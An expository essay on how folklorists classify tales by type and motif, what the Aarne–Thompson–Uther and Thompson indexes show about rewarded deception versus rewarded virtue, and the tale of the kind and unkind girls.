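# What Folktale Classification Shows About the Norms Stories Transmit

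## How folklorists classify stories, and what it means for a story to teach a norm

Folklorists classify traditional stories by numbering their plots and story elements. They took this up in earnest in the early twentieth century, because collectors kept finding what looked like the same story in countries far apart and needed a common way to refer to it. Their catalogues now cover most regions of the world, and scholars still use them to find related tales.

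The catalogues also bear on whether a culture's stories teach its good norms, although their compilers did not set out to answer this. Many people believe that they do, and that children who grow up on these stories learn to be kind and to keep their word. Someone who read every catalogued folktale, and had nothing else to learn from, would find a girl who comes home covered in gold because she helped an old woman, but also a thief who ends up rich and admired because he was very good at stealing. What that reader should conclude about how to behave depends on what the catalogues contain and on what it means for a story to teach something.

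### Tale types, motifs and variants

In the fable of the fox and the crow, a crow sits in a tree with a piece of cheese in its beak. A fox who wants the cheese praises the crow's feathers and wonders aloud whether its voice is as fine. The crow opens its beak to sing, the cheese drops, and the fox eats it.

Folklorists classify this story in two ways. The whole plot belongs to a tale type, ATU 57, "Raven with Cheese in His Mouth". (ATU stands for Aarne, Thompson and Uther, the three scholars behind the index.) The trick of flattering an owner into dropping his food is a motif, a smaller recurring element such as an episode, a figure or an image. Its number is K334.1, in the deceptions chapter of a separate motif catalogue. Each recorded telling of a tale type is a variant, so the ancient fable attributed to Aesop and Jean de La Fontaine's French verse of 1668 are both variants of ATU 57.

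The fox and the crow is so short that it has little more than one motif. Most tale types combine several, and tellers swap them freely. *Learning a Better Motif Index* (Yarlott and Finlayson, 2016) gives the example of Cinderella (ATU 510A), which listeners will still recognise if the carriage made from a pumpkin (F861.4.3) becomes some other vehicle or disappears. The variants resemble one another because they share motifs, but no single motif is essential. Variants of the same tale type can also differ in ways that matter morally. In Charles Perrault's 1697 version of Cinderella, she forgives her stepsisters and finds them husbands at court, while in the Brothers Grimm's best-known version, birds peck out the sisters' eyes.

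Stith Thompson, the American folklorist who compiled the main motif catalogue, never strictly defined a motif, but he wanted each one to have "something out of the ordinary" about it. Eating from a magic table is a motif, for example, while ordinary eating is not. The catalogue is therefore a limited source of moral guidance, because most decent behaviour is ordinary. Thompson's rule would leave out a merchant who gives the right change.

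### The three catalogues

The Finnish folklorist Antti Aarne published the first version of the tale-type index in 1910. Thompson translated and enlarged it in 1928 and enlarged it again in 1961. The current revision, which the German folklorist Hans-Jörg Uther published in 2004, has seven divisions.

| Division | Numbers | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tales | 1–299 | Fox, wolf, bear and other animals that talk and scheme |
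| Tales of magic | 300–749 | Most of what English speakers call fairy tales |
| Religious tales | 750–849 | God, saints or the devil among ordinary people |
| Realistic tales | 850–999 | Plots of courtship, fidelity and cleverness, mostly without magic |
| Tales of the stupid ogre | 1000–1199 | A person outwits a giant or a devil |
| Anecdotes and jokes | 1200–1999 | Fools, married couples, clergymen, thieves, liars |
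| Formula tales | 2000–2399 | Chains and cumulative tales such as "The House That Jack Built" |

Aarne and his successors sorted stories by the kind of character, the presence of magic and the form of the telling, but not by moral. The tales of magic so include both "The Kind and the Unkind Girls" (ATU 480), which rewards good conduct, and "Puss in Boots" (ATU 545B), which rewards a string of lies.

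Thompson's second major work, the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, was first published between 1932 and 1936. Yarlott and Finlayson count 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs in it. Hollins University's library guide *ENG 275* lists its 23 lettered chapters: mythological motifs (A), animals (B), tabu (C), magic (D), the dead (E), marvels (F), ogres (G), tests (H), the wise and the foolish (J), deceptions (K), reversal of fortune (L), ordaining the future (M), chance and fate (N), society (P), rewards and punishments (Q), captives and fugitives (R), unnatural cruelty (S), sex (T), the nature of life (U), religion (V), traits of character (W), humour (X) and a miscellaneous remainder (Z). Thompson skipped I, O and Y, the first two probably because they look like numerals.

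Within a chapter, the numbering places narrower categories inside broader ones. A1700 is the creation of animals, A1800 the creation of mammals, A1810 the creation of felines and A1811 the creation of the domestic cat. A1811.3 is a cat of divine origin that is really praying when it purrs. The level of detail is uneven. Thompson has an entry for a cat that borrows a measure to make its master look rich, but none for the fox that plays the same trick in a Russian tale.

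Some of the chapter headings look moral. Chapter Q includes "Murder punished" (Q211), but chapter U includes "Small trespasses punished; large crimes condoned" (U11), and in an entry in chapter K a thief becomes a monk to rob the monastery (K311.4). Each entry records only that something happens in some story, so the entries do not contradict one another.

The Russian anthropologist and folklorist Yuri Berezkin compiled the third catalogue, beginning with the indigenous peoples of the Americas and later adding the Old World. The economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) used it in *Folklore* to compare stories with present-day attitudes such as trust. They report that their version covers 958 peoples and 2,564 motifs, which Berezkin drew from 6,239 books and articles in 32 languages. About half the motifs concern adventures and tricks, and the rest the cosmos and the origins of things. The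 most widespread motif, in which a bride's relatives set the hero deadly tasks, occurs in 355 of the 958 traditions. Another, in which oyster shells are black because the oyster burned in a great fire, occurs in two.

Berezkin's "motif" is sometimes much larger than Thompson's. He treats the whole plot of "The Kind and the Unkind Girls", of which other researchers have studied 700 European variants, as a single motif. He records whether a people has a motif, but not how many versions exist or how popular they are, and he leaves out motifs known from only one people. The amount of collecting also varies a great deal. The Russians have the most motifs in the catalogue, while the Yeyi of northwestern Botswana have one, surely because so little was written down there. Counting the entries in either catalogue therefore shows how many kinds of episode the compilers distinguished, but not how often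 people told each one.

All three catalogues serve the study of how stories spread. Aarne belonged to the Finnish or historical-geographical school, whose members gathered every variant of a tale they could find, noted the place and date of each, compared the details, and tried to work out where the tale began and which way it travelled. Thompson travelled to Finland to meet the school's leader, Kaarle Krohn, and according to *American Folklore Scholarship* he remembered the trip as something like a pilgrimage. Berezkin is interested in migrations and contacts between peoples, some of them prehistoric. He does not try to infer the moral of a story, and words such as "honesty" and "courage" rarely appear in his descriptions. In *Four Functions of Folklore*, the anthropologist William Bascom (1954) remarked that the Finnish school had shown little interest in why characters in tales do things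 that the tellers themselves forbid. That question hardly matters for a study of distribution, because a researcher can trace a plot from India to Ireland without knowing whether the people who told it approved of it.

### Norms, and how a story might carry one

A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, which often differs from what people believe others actually do. Everyone in a town may know that half the shopkeepers cheat on their taxes and still agree that nobody should. Nearly everyone may eat breakfast without thinking it wrong to skip it. Social psychologists call the expectation an injunctive norm and the common practice a descriptive norm. Stories can affect beliefs about either. Someone who hears many tales about thieving millers may come to believe that millers steal without coming to believe that they should.

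A story can fail to carry a norm in more than one way, as the fable of the fox and the crow shows. The outcome is what happens in the plot to the character who acts. Here the fox gets the crow's cheese by lying, so the tale is a case of rewarded deception. Endorsement is whether the teller, or the community the tale belongs to, presents the act as right. La Fontaine does not recommend flattery. His fox tells the crow that flatterers live at the expense of those who listen to them, and the crow vows not to be fooled again, so the lesson is for people who might be flattered. Uptake is what listeners believe or do differently afterwards. In his treatise on education *Émile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau complained that children laugh at the crow, take a liking to the fox, and learn how to get the cheese out of someone else's mouth. Rousseau offered this as an observation and did no experiment,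 so he may have been mistaken about most children. But his complaint makes sense only if a fable's outcome can differ from what its author endorses, and its uptake from what the author intended.

Outcomes, endorsement and uptake each require different evidence. A plot summary is enough to identify an outcome, so the catalogues are useful for outcomes. Identifying endorsement usually requires knowing something about the telling. Bascom listed what a collector should record along with the words: who tells the story and to whom, when and where, how the audience responds, what class of story the people themselves take it to be, and what they think of that class. The last two matter because peoples differ in which stories they believe. The Trobriand Islanders of Melanesia, whom Bronisław Malinowski studied, distinguish fairy tales, which they treat as fiction, from legends, which they believe,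 and myths, which they hold sacred. Ashanti storytellers in West Africa opened by announcing that they did not really mean what they were about to say, while the northern Ojibwa of North America regarded all their stories as true. A successful lie in a sacred history is not obviously the same moral evidence as a successful lie in an avowed joke, though the two could share a motif number. Uptake cannot be established from the text alone, because somebody has to observe the listeners.

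### Tales as a mirror of custom

Anthropologists were studying tales for evidence of a people's way of life well before Bascom. In 1916, Franz Boas, who trained many of the leading American anthropologists of his time, indexed the tales of the Tsimshian of northern British Columbia for every mention of houses, canoes, marriages, quarrels and so on. He later did the same with the tales of the Kwakiutl of Vancouver Island and the nearby mainland. In *Kwakiutl Culture as Reflected in Mythology*, Boas (1935) reasoned that narrators presumably put into their tales whatever interests them, so a description based on the tales should be freer of a European observer's bias than one based on the observer's own notes.

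The method worked fairly well for social institutions. The Tsimshian trace descent through the mother, and their tales are full of dealings between a man and his sister's son. The Kwakiutl do not have matrilineal clans of this kind, and Boas found no mention of that relationship in their tales. He also reported gaps, such as the Kwakiutl belief that a wife's infidelity brought her husband bad luck, which does not appear in their stories. Boas warned that narrators tend to leave out what is self-evident to them. If so, the norms a people takes most for granted may be the hardest to find in its tales.

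In a short passage headed "Ethics", Boas infers norms directly from plots. A tribe kills a novice who torments it with his new powers. The tribe bewitches a chief who gives too many potlatches (feasts at which the host distributes property), and another chief dies because he married all the princesses. From these and similar cases, Boas infers a "decided objection to 'overdoing'". The inference is plausible because several independent plots support it and the tribe itself does the punishing.

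Boas had more trouble working out the norms on adultery. In several stories a man who tries to kill a seducer comes to a bad end, which suggests that seduction does not deserve death. But in one of the most popular stories, the hero finds his wife in bed with her lover, kills the man, and then defeats the relatives who come for revenge. Boas proposed that a husband who catches the pair in the act may have rights that a father guarding his daughter lacks. He may have been right, but the plots alone would fit other rules, or no rule, equally well. He also noted that warriors in the tales murder harmless guests to show their contempt for life, and that these acts "seem to be accepted as proof of their prowess". The word "seem" is important because Boas was inferring an endorsement from an outcome.

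Ruth Benedict, a student of Boas, found that the tales of the Zuni, a Pueblo people of New Mexico, clearly did not mirror their lives. She published *Zuni Mythology* in 1935, after two summers with them. The Zuni were strictly monogamous, but a hero in their tales may marry eight women at once. Parents in the tales constantly abandon newborn children, which Zuni parents did not do. Characters who want to die summon Apache raiders to kill them, although suicide was unknown among the Zuni. Characters also settle grudges by killing the offender. In life a grudge led to malicious gossip, and homicide was so rare that nobody could remember a case.

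Benedict accepted that some details in the Zuni tales preserve older customs. Characters climb into houses by a ladder through the roof, for example, though doors had been common since 1888. She rejected this explanation for polygamy on two grounds, which Bascom sets out. She doubted that folklore anywhere reflects conditions as remote as those before Pueblo culture took shape. And elsewhere in North America, where most peoples allowed a man several wives, marriage to many wives was not a prominent theme in the stories. If tales simply recorded present or past custom, the theme should be more prominent among those peoples than at Zuni. Benedict concluded that the eight wives were a fantasy on a par with seven-league boots, and that much of the violence was a daydream that compensated for what Zuni life did not permit. She had earlier noticed the same acceptance of polygamy at Cochiti, another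 monogamous pueblo, in tales that the online archive Sacred Texts reproduces.

The daydream theory is hard to test, and Benedict was cautious about it in the case of polygamy. Her negative result is much firmer, since nobody could have inferred Zuni marriage rules or the Zuni homicide rate from the plots of Zuni stories. Tellers of the same story also did not always agree about who was in the right. *Story Telling Is Real Art With Zuni Indian*, a newspaper account of her book, describes how men and women told the story of the deserted husband. A woman's version focused on the wife's grievance that her husband never complimented her cooking, and on her revenge. The men left all that out and began with the husband's plan to bring calamity on the pueblo because his wife was unfaithful.

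Morris Opler was sceptical at first but came to think that the myths of the Jicarilla Apache were a "surprisingly accurate guide" to how the Jicarilla behaved and felt. But Bascom noticed that Opler's collection includes a tale in which Coyote, the trickster of many Native American traditions, violates the strict rule that a man must avoid his mother-in-law. Opler later worked among the Lipan Apache, the only one of the four groups he had studied that did not require this avoidance, and their Coyote stories had no such episode. Two peoples are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a story about breaking a rule can be good evidence that the rule exists, perhaps because the story isn't funny without it.

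### Bascom's four functions

Bascom discussed this mismatch between tales and conduct in his presidential address to the American Folklore Society in December 1953, published the following year. He asked what folklore does for the people who tell it and listen to it, and described four functions.

The first is amusement, in which Bascom included escape in fantasy from the limits that society and nature impose. His best example comes from R. S. Rattray's work among the Ashanti. Rattray watched a performer mimic an old man covered with the sores of yaws while the audience roared with laughter. When he suggested to a neighbour that this was unkind, the man agreed that in everyday life people were not allowed to laugh at such a person, or at the cheating of priests and the rascality of chiefs. But they could laugh at these things during storytelling, which he thought was good for everyone.

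The second function is to justify a society's rituals and institutions to the people who live under them. Bascom took this from Malinowski, who called myth a "charter". When somebody doubts an accepted practice, there is usually a story to support it. The third is education. Among the Chaga of East Africa, adults frightened small children into obedience with ogre tales and later told them fables meant to teach diligence and respect for parents. The fourth is social control over people who already know the rules. A Jicarilla who misbehaved might be asked scathingly whether he had no grandparent to tell him the stories. An Ashanti slave could shame a cruel master by telling a tale about the master's faults, provided the slave named no one and declared the tale make-believe.

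Bascom then grouped all four under one heading, the stability of culture, and drew from this what he called the basic paradox of folklore. People use folklore to pass on their institutions and press one another to conform, but also as an approved outlet for the frustrations those institutions cause. On this account, a tale of kindness rewarded can help keep a society as it is by teaching children the rule, and a tale of successful theft can help by giving some relief to adults who are tired of the rule.

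This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a trickster's victory must show approval of cheating. But if stories that uphold a rule and stories that flout it both count as supporting the social order, it is hard to say what story would count against the theory. Bascom's evidence is also uneven. Much of his material on social control concerns proverbs, especially African ones, which speakers aim at a particular person's conduct at a particular moment. Bascom himself said that each form of folklore needs separate study, and a tale told for entertainment may well have less effect than a proverb quoted at a boy who has just stolen something.

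Bascom offered one test. He wrote that folklore often condemns laziness, and asked whether any of it suggests that a person should destroy or even disregard the institutions of his society. He evidently expected the answer to be no. The tale-type index has many plots in which somebody robs a rich man or makes a fool of a priest and is better off for it. Whether these are counterexamples depends on how their tellers meant them, which a type number doesn't record.

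## Deceptions, rewards and punishments in the standard indexes

Thompson put deceptions in chapter K of the *Motif-Index* (K0 to K2399) and rewards and punishments in chapter Q (Q0 to Q599), so he set aside four times as many numbers for deceptions. The tale-type index has a similar imbalance. These figures are poor evidence that traditional stories mostly teach people to cheat, because the entries differ so much in what they stand for.

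### Chapter K, deceptions

Thompson grouped the deceptions partly by what the deceiver achieves and partly by the method. The table follows the headings in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives*, which applies Thompson's numbers to medieval German romances, epics and comic tales. The German index omits K1400–K1499, so the table takes the heading for that range from Thompson.

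| Numbers | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| K0–99 | Contests won by deception | A wise man disguised as a monk beats a learned heretic in debate |
| K100–299 | Deceptive bargains | A buyer pays for as much land as an ox hide will cover, then cuts the hide into strips |
| K300–499 | Thefts and cheats | A sexton persuades a stingy parson to fake the theft of his pig, then steals it |
| K500–699 | Escape by deception | An executioner spares his victim and brings back an animal's heart |
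| K700–799 | Capture by deception | Greek soldiers enter Troy inside a wooden horse |
| K800–999 | Fatal deception | A host invites his enemies to a banquet and kills them |
| K1000–1199 | Deception into self-injury | A fox talks a wolf into fishing through the ice with its tail, which freezes fast |
| K1200–1299 | Deception into a humiliating position | A woman gets the philosopher Aristotle to carry her on his back |
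| K1300–1399 | Seduction or deceptive marriage | A man seduces a woman by posing as a god |
| K1400–1499 | Dupe's property destroyed | A servant takes his orders literally and wrecks his master's goods |
| K1500–1599 | Deceptions connected with adultery | An adulteress outwits her husband |
| K1600–1699 | Deceiver falls into own trap | An ogre means to kill his guests in the night and kills his own children |
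| K1700–1799 | Deception through bluffing | A weak animal frightens a strong one with boasts |
| K1800–1899 | Deception by disguise or illusion | A king goes among his subjects in disguise |
| K1900–1999 | Impostures | A false bride takes the true bride's place |
| K2000–2099 | Hypocrites | A wolf offers to act as midwife to a sow |
| K2100–2199 | False accusations | A woman accuses a man who refused her of rape |
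| K2200–2299 | Villains and traitors | A wife plots against her husband |
| K2300–2399 | Other deceptions | A starving town pretends to have plenty of food, and the besiegers leave |

A few of these headings, such as "Hypocrites" and "Villains and traitors", are already negative judgments. In other groups, the deceiver is often the most decent person in the story. The executioner who brings back an animal's heart (K512.2) is familiar from "Snow White", where a huntsman spares the girl the queen has ordered him to kill. The German index also has women who escape danger by dressing as men. Counting every K entry as support for dishonesty would therefore include acts of mercy like the huntsman's.

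Deceit that fails has its own group, K1600–K1699, with 100 of the chapter's 2,400 numbers. Even in this group, the honest do not necessarily win. In K1611, an ogre's guests swap caps with his children in the dark, and he kills his own children by mistake. The guests win because they are better deceivers than he is.

Some failed tricks also appear under the type of trick attempted. The German index separates a fox who persuades a cock to come down and talk to him (K815.1) from a fox who only tries to (K815.1.1), but few entries make that distinction. A count of the K1600s therefore misses some deceivers who fail, and a count of the rest of the chapter includes them among the successes.

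### Chapter Q, rewards and punishments

Thompson's revised *Motif-index of folk-literature* (1955) has 130 entries for deeds rewarded (Q10–Q99), counting every separately numbered line, including headings. Of these, 58 are for kindness, which for Thompson includes generosity and hospitality, and 22 are for piety. Another 16 cover qualities such as humility and loyalty, and 33 cover a mixed group that includes fearlessness, chastity and playing the flute. The remaining entry is the general heading.

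The same method gives 20 entries for punished deceptions (Q260–Q268), including treachery, imposture, perjury, broken promises and flattery. Thompson placed swindlers, slander and deceiving a divine emperor elsewhere in the chapter, and adding them brings the total to 26. Punished sexual sins have 44 entries, and punished impiety, such as neglecting to fast or dancing naked in church, has 78.

Deceptions are far more numerous. Jokisch (2025), in *Towards a Machine-Readable Classification System based on Thompson's Motif-Index*, counts 104 sub-motifs under a single K entry, "Fatal deception into trickster's power" (K810). Thompson distinguished five times as many ways of luring a victim to his death as forms of punished deception in the whole Q260 group.

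Some of the norms in chapter Q are ones a modern parent would not recognise as good. A girl is punished for becoming pregnant (Q254), and people are punished for dancing (Q386). Depending on who told the story, the punishment may be for denying pagan gods (Q225.2) or for converting from paganism to Christianity (Q232.1). A thief is rewarded for his cleverness with marriage to a princess (Q91.1). Under "Generosity rewarded", Thompson even lists an Irish chieftain whose excessive hospitality makes him poor (Q42.1.3).

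Thompson's index has few entries for honesty. Integrity, truth-speaking and honesty have one each (Q68, Q68.1, Q68.2), and uprightness has three more, including one about a captive knight who goes free because he kept his word. One of the best-known fables about honesty is classified elsewhere. A woodsman drops his axe in the water, and the god Hermes offers him a gold axe and then a silver one. The woodsman admits that neither is his and gets a reward, while a companion who tries to profit from the same situation loses his axe. Thompson put this fable under "Moderate request rewarded; immoderate punished" (Q3.1) because he took its point to be the woodsman's modesty.

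Thompson placed other virtues outside chapter Q. Masa's *Motif List*, an online guide to his headings, lists chastity in chapter T and religious virtues in chapter V. Chapter L, "Reversal of fortune", includes modesty that brings a reward and pride that leads to a downfall. Thompson also put kindness among the favourable traits of character (W10), so the index has a place outside chapter Q for a kind act that earns nothing.

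Chapter K lists motifs in which somebody deceives, whatever the outcome, and chapter Q lists motifs in which somebody is rewarded or punished for any reason. The two chapters are therefore not opposites. A fair comparison would require the index to include every act of kindness, rewarded or not, but Thompson left most of them out as too ordinary to be motifs.

Chapter Q is also hard to interpret because many of its entries cite only Irish saints' legends, Jewish religious tradition or Spanish exempla, the short moral stories that medieval preachers used in sermons. An exemplum usually makes clear what it endorses, since a preacher told it to make a point. But a large number of such entries is better evidence of what clergy wanted people to believe than of what people told one another at home.

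### Tale types with moral plots

The tale-type index has fewer entries than the *Motif-Index* and describes whole plots, so it shows more clearly who ends up better off. Three groups, with 384 numbers in total, are mainly about trickery: the clever fox (ATU 1–69), the stupid ogre (ATU 1000–1199) and the clever man (ATU 1525–1639), which includes the master thieves. Four groups, with 80 numbers in total, have headings that suggest a moral: "God Rewards and Punishes" (ATU 750–779), "The Truth Comes to Light" (780–799), "Proofs of Fidelity and Innocence" (880–899) and "Good Precepts" (910–919). These totals include many vacant numbers, because Aarne left gaps for types that nobody had yet collected.

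The fox in these tales is fairly ruthless. In a passage from Thompson's survey *The Folktale* that Masa reproduces, the fox denies stealing the food he shares with the bear and swears he is innocent by touching an iron trap. The bear swears too, but strikes the iron so hard that the trap closes on his paws. In another tale (type 20C), a nut falls on a cock's head and the animals flee, believing the world is about to end. In despair they agree to eat one another, and the fox persuades them to start with the smallest.

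But the fox sometimes loses. A cock caught in his mouth often escapes by getting him to speak (ATU 6). He tends to beat the wolf and the bear, which are stronger than he is, and to lose to birds, which are weaker. A listener could conclude that cleverness is rewarded or that bullies are stupid, but neither lesson quite amounts to approval of lying.

The ogre tales are similar. In one, a man and an ogre farm together and agree to divide the crop (ATU 1030). The man offers the ogre whatever grows below ground and plants wheat, then offers him whatever grows above ground and plants turnips. The deception is rewarded, but the victim is an ogre, and in many of the neighbouring tales the victim is the devil or a cruel employer who has set an impossible contract. A teller who would never cheat a neighbour might happily tell such a tale.

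In some versions of the crop division the partners are a fox and a bear, and the 1961 index listed these versions separately as an animal tale (9B). The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp had already complained in the 1920s that a tale could change category if a peasant deceived a bear instead of a devil. A count of tale types about deceit can therefore include the same trick twice.

Virtue is also more common in the index than its headings suggest. Thompson's entry for the kind and the unkind (Q2) cites 17 tale types. In this motif, a courteous character helps an old person or an animal and a rude one refuses. Fifteen of the types are classed as tales of magic, a heading that doesn't suggest a moral, although religious tales are better known for rewarding good conduct.

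### Why a raw count misleads

In a raw count, Q2 and the princess who marries a thief (Q91.1) are one motif each. Thompson cites tellings of Q2 from Ireland, Spain, China, Korea, Indonesia, North America and much of Africa, as well as the 17 types, but for Q91.1 he cites only one index of Italian novellas. Yarlott and Finlayson found that 41,796 of the 46,248 motifs have references to tales or tale types, which leaves 4,452, nearly a tenth, with none.

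The number of motifs Thompson listed under a subject depended partly on the subject itself. A storyteller can reward a kind girl just by having someone give her gold, but getting a thief past a guard takes a method, and each new method is a new motif. A good trick is also more likely than a good deed to meet Thompson's test of being out of the ordinary. Chapter K, on deceptions, would therefore probably be longer than chapter Q, on rewards and punishments, even if every storyteller had disapproved of deceit.

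A single story can also contribute many entries. *Reinhart Fuchs*, a late twelfth-century German poem about a fox, appears in the Austrian Academy's index under at least 29 deception motifs. In one episode the fox persuades a cock to come down and crow with its eyes shut, and the editors give this three numbers (K721, K770 and K815.1). They give a fourth (K561.1) to the cock's escape a few lines later. All four motifs are successful deceptions, although the fox ends up with nothing to eat. In the South American collection that Jokisch studied, each story has twelve motifs on average.

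The effect of counting tellings instead of types is easiest to see in a small example. The catalogue below is invented.

| Invented tale type | Main conduct | Recorded variants |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a priest's horse | Deceit | 30 |
| A fox steals a cartload of fish | Deceit | 25 |
| A farmer cheats an ogre at harvest | Deceit | 12 |
| A servant makes a fool of his master | Deceit | 8 |
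| A girl helps an old woman and comes home rich | Virtue | 140 |
| A poor couple shelter a saint, who rewards them | Virtue | 60 |

Deceit leads by four to two when counted by types, but virtue leads by 200 to 75 when counted by variants. Weighting by variants seems the better method because it comes closer to what people heard, but it assumes that collectors wrote down whatever they were told. If they disapproved of the thief and recorded only one telling in ten, the true figure for that tale would be 300, and deceit would lead by 345 to 200.

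Accurately weighting the whole index would require a reliable count of variants for every type. *Bearing a Bag-of-Tales* (Hagedorn and Darányi, 2022) presents an open corpus of annotated folktales that researchers can count by machine. According to Hagedorn, it holds 1,518 tales from 182 types, about eight per type. The corpus is useful for training software to recognise tale types, but it gives little evidence of how often people told each one.

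### Dundes's critique and the missing material

The American folklorist Alan Dundes published a critique of both indexes in 1997, though he was not hostile to them. He wrote that identifying stories by type or motif number had become "an international sine qua non among bona fide folklorists", as quoted in Art and Popular Culture's *Aarne–Thompson–Uther Index*. According to Yarlott and Finlayson, he complained that the subcategories overlap, that motifs are missing, and that Thompson had censored the material, mainly for obscenity.

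Thompson had been open about the censorship. In the chapter on humour, he left X700 to X749 vacant for obscene jokes, of which he thought there were thousands, and said they were beyond the scope of his work. He excluded humour that he thought had no point except its obscenity, but he did include seduction and adultery, which have whole groups in chapter K.

The omission of bawdy jokes affects the moral balance of Thompson's index, though nobody knows by how much. Many bawdy stories depend on a trick. In one that Thompson did include (K1363.1), a man persuades an innocent girl that sex is a religious duty, which he calls putting the devil in hell. If the missing jokes are like this one, a complete index would contain even more deception, and more of it would clearly not be meant to teach good conduct.

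Dundes had objected to counting motifs well before 1997. The Estonian-language essay *Kas folklooris on üldse motiive?* ("Are There Any Motifs in Folklore at All?") cites his 1962 remark that motifs are inadequate as numerical units. An actor, an object and an incident can all be motifs, so a count of motifs adds together different kinds of things. The essay also describes a 1964 address by Melville Jacobs, then president of the American Folklore Society, who did not accept "motif" as a proper term and kept referring to the "so-called motif".

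The tale-type index also has geographical gaps. The Folklore Fellows' *Classifying folktales* notes that Thompson conceded his index really covered Europe, West Asia and the lands settled by their peoples. In the introduction to a new edition, Uther (2024) admits that the density of evidence is still uneven. Small ethnic groups often have their own entries, while a country as large as India has no regional breakdown, and he documents only printed material. Any claim about the world's stories based on the index's totals therefore partly reflects where folklorists worked and what publishers printed.

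### Jokisch's analysis

Jokisch, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, tested how well the *Motif-Index* works for comparing cultures by computer. He used 1,969 stories from 19 indigenous South American cultures. Johannes Wilbert and Karin Simoneau, who edited the stories, had tagged them with 6,338 motifs, but nearly half of these occurred in only one story. Jokisch found that 129,653 of the more than 1.7 million possible pairs of stories from different cultures shared at least one motif. Of these pairs, 81 per cent shared just one motif, and only 1,477 pairs shared five or more.

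He also objected to a practice that resembles the comparison of K with Q. Wilbert and Simoneau's volumes report what percentage of a people's motifs fall in each part of the index, as though this described the people's stories. But the chapters range from 172 motifs in U (the nature of life) to 8,282 in D (magic). The volume on the Warao of Venezuela has 233 motifs from D and 29 from U, which makes magic seem dominant, but relative to the size of the two chapters, the Warao stories draw on U about six times as heavily as on D. Neither figure correctly describes the stories, because Thompson's chapters were not samples.

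The wording of the entries is as inconsistent as the chapter sizes. Jokisch found two separate entries for the origin of tattooing, and one for the enmity between jackals and alligators that Thompson took from India, where there are no alligators. He also cites Torborg Lundell's 1986 study of gender bias in the index, which found that Thompson often made female characters the passive party. The entry for a man marrying a star-woman is "Mortal marries star-girl", but the one for a woman marrying a star-man is "Star takes mortal maiden as wife". Thompson's own assumptions shaped these entries, though they look like neutral descriptions of the plot.

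Jokisch addresses this by rewriting each motif as a network of simple statements. He breaks "Birds from body of slain ogre" into the statements that someone kills an ogre, the ogre has a body, and the body turns into birds. A computer can then work out that any story with this motif also contains the simpler motif "Ogre killed" (G512). He rewrote 1,834 motifs in two weeks and used them to infer 1,839 simpler motifs that must be present in the stories. Wilbert and Simoneau had tagged only 227 of these. Adding the rest raised the number of pairs sharing at least five motifs by about 156 per cent.

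If careful editors omitted seven out of eight of the motifs that their own tags implied, the lack of a kindness motif beside a story is weak evidence that nobody in it was kind. The networks may well make such gaps easier to fill, but they would not settle the moral question, because Jokisch follows the folklorist Heda Jason in treating motifs as free of context. The same motif can appear in a story and in a parody of it.

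### What the indexes establish

Despite these faults, the indexes are good evidence that particular plots exist and that different people kept telling them. Thompson's references for tales of the kind and the unkind span five continents. The trick that gets the cheese from the raven appears in three of the German texts, from the end of the twelfth century to about 1345.

The indexes include dozens of well-documented tale types in which a deceiver prospers, and even one would be enough to reject the belief that traditional stories always reward the good and punish the bad. The opposite belief, that folktales are fundamentally cynical, is just as easy to reject. Neither rejection depends on counting tale types, so the indexes' uneven chapters and missing jokes do not affect it.

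## The Kind and the Unkind Girls, a tale that rewards good conduct

ATU 480, "The Kind and the Unkind Girls", is probably the best evidence that folktales teach good norms. A girl behaves well towards the strangers she meets and comes home rich. Her sister wants the same reward, behaves badly, and comes home covered in pitch or with toads falling from her mouth. Storytellers on several continents knew the tale, and many had a character explain why each girl got what she did.

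### "Frau Holle" and the paired plot

The best-known version is Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm's *Frau Holle*. A widow favours her lazy daughter and makes her hard-working stepdaughter sit by a well and spin until her fingers bleed. The stepdaughter drops her reel into the well, jumps in after it, and wakes in a meadow. Loaves in an oven beg her to take them out before they burn, and an apple tree asks her to shake it. She does both, then keeps house for Frau Holle, an old woman whose feather bed makes snow fall on earth when someone shakes it. When the girl grows homesick, Frau Holle leads her to a gate, where a shower of gold sticks to her, and tells her it is hers "because you have been so industrious".

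The widow then sends her own daughter down the well. This girl leaves the bread in the oven, walks past the apples, works hard for one day, and by the third day doesn't want to get up. At the gate a kettle of pitch pours over her, and the pitch sticks to her for the rest of her life.

The plot resembles a controlled experiment. Both girls meet the same oven, tree and employer, but they behave differently and get opposite results. A listener can compare the two girls to work out which acts mattered, a comparison that a tale with only one heroine does not allow.

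The control is imperfect, because the Grimms' girls also differ in looks and parentage. The industrious one is beautiful and the lazy one ugly, so a listener could conclude that beauty brings gold. Other variants help rule this out, because they keep the difference in conduct but drop the difference in looks or parentage. Ashliman (2019) collects eighteen variants in English in *Frau Holle and Other Tales of Type 480*. In the one from the Philippines both sisters are beautiful, and in Charles Perrault's "The Fairies" both are the widow's own daughters. Both girls were also the widow's own daughters in the Grimms' first edition of "Frau Holle" in 1812, which Ashliman (1999) sets beside the final text in *Frau Holle*.

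One German variant, "Saint Joseph in the Woods", has three levels of generosity. The youngest of three sisters gives the saint more than half of her porridge and offers to sleep on the straw. She finds a bag of money that she can barely carry. The second sister offers to share both the food and the bed, and she finds a bag of money as long as a hand. The eldest leaves him the scrapings, takes the bed, and gets a second nose, which the saint removes only after she begs him.

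### How widespread the tale is

The American folklorist Warren Roberts published the standard study, *The Tale of the Kind and the Unkind Girls*, in 1958. SurLaLune Fairy Tales' *Diamonds & Toads* still recommends it as the fullest bibliography of variants. Roberts used the historical-geographical method to distinguish an older form of the tale from a newer one, and traced its origin to the Near East. The Slovak scholar Viera Gašparíková thought the tale was fairly recent and came from a Romance-speaking part of Europe. According to *How oral traditions develop*, scholars who used Roberts's method often assumed that a tale degenerates as it moves away from a pure original. This assumption is unhelpful for a study of norms, because a narrator who changed the test may have done so to suit local ideas of how a girl should behave.

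Ross, Greenhill and Atkinson (2013), in *Population structure and cultural geography of a folktale in Europe*, studied how variants of the tale differ, without looking for an original. They analysed 700 variants from 31 European populations, defined by language and ethnicity, with methods that geneticists use on human populations. These methods separate variation within populations from variation between them, and test whether versions grow less alike with distance.

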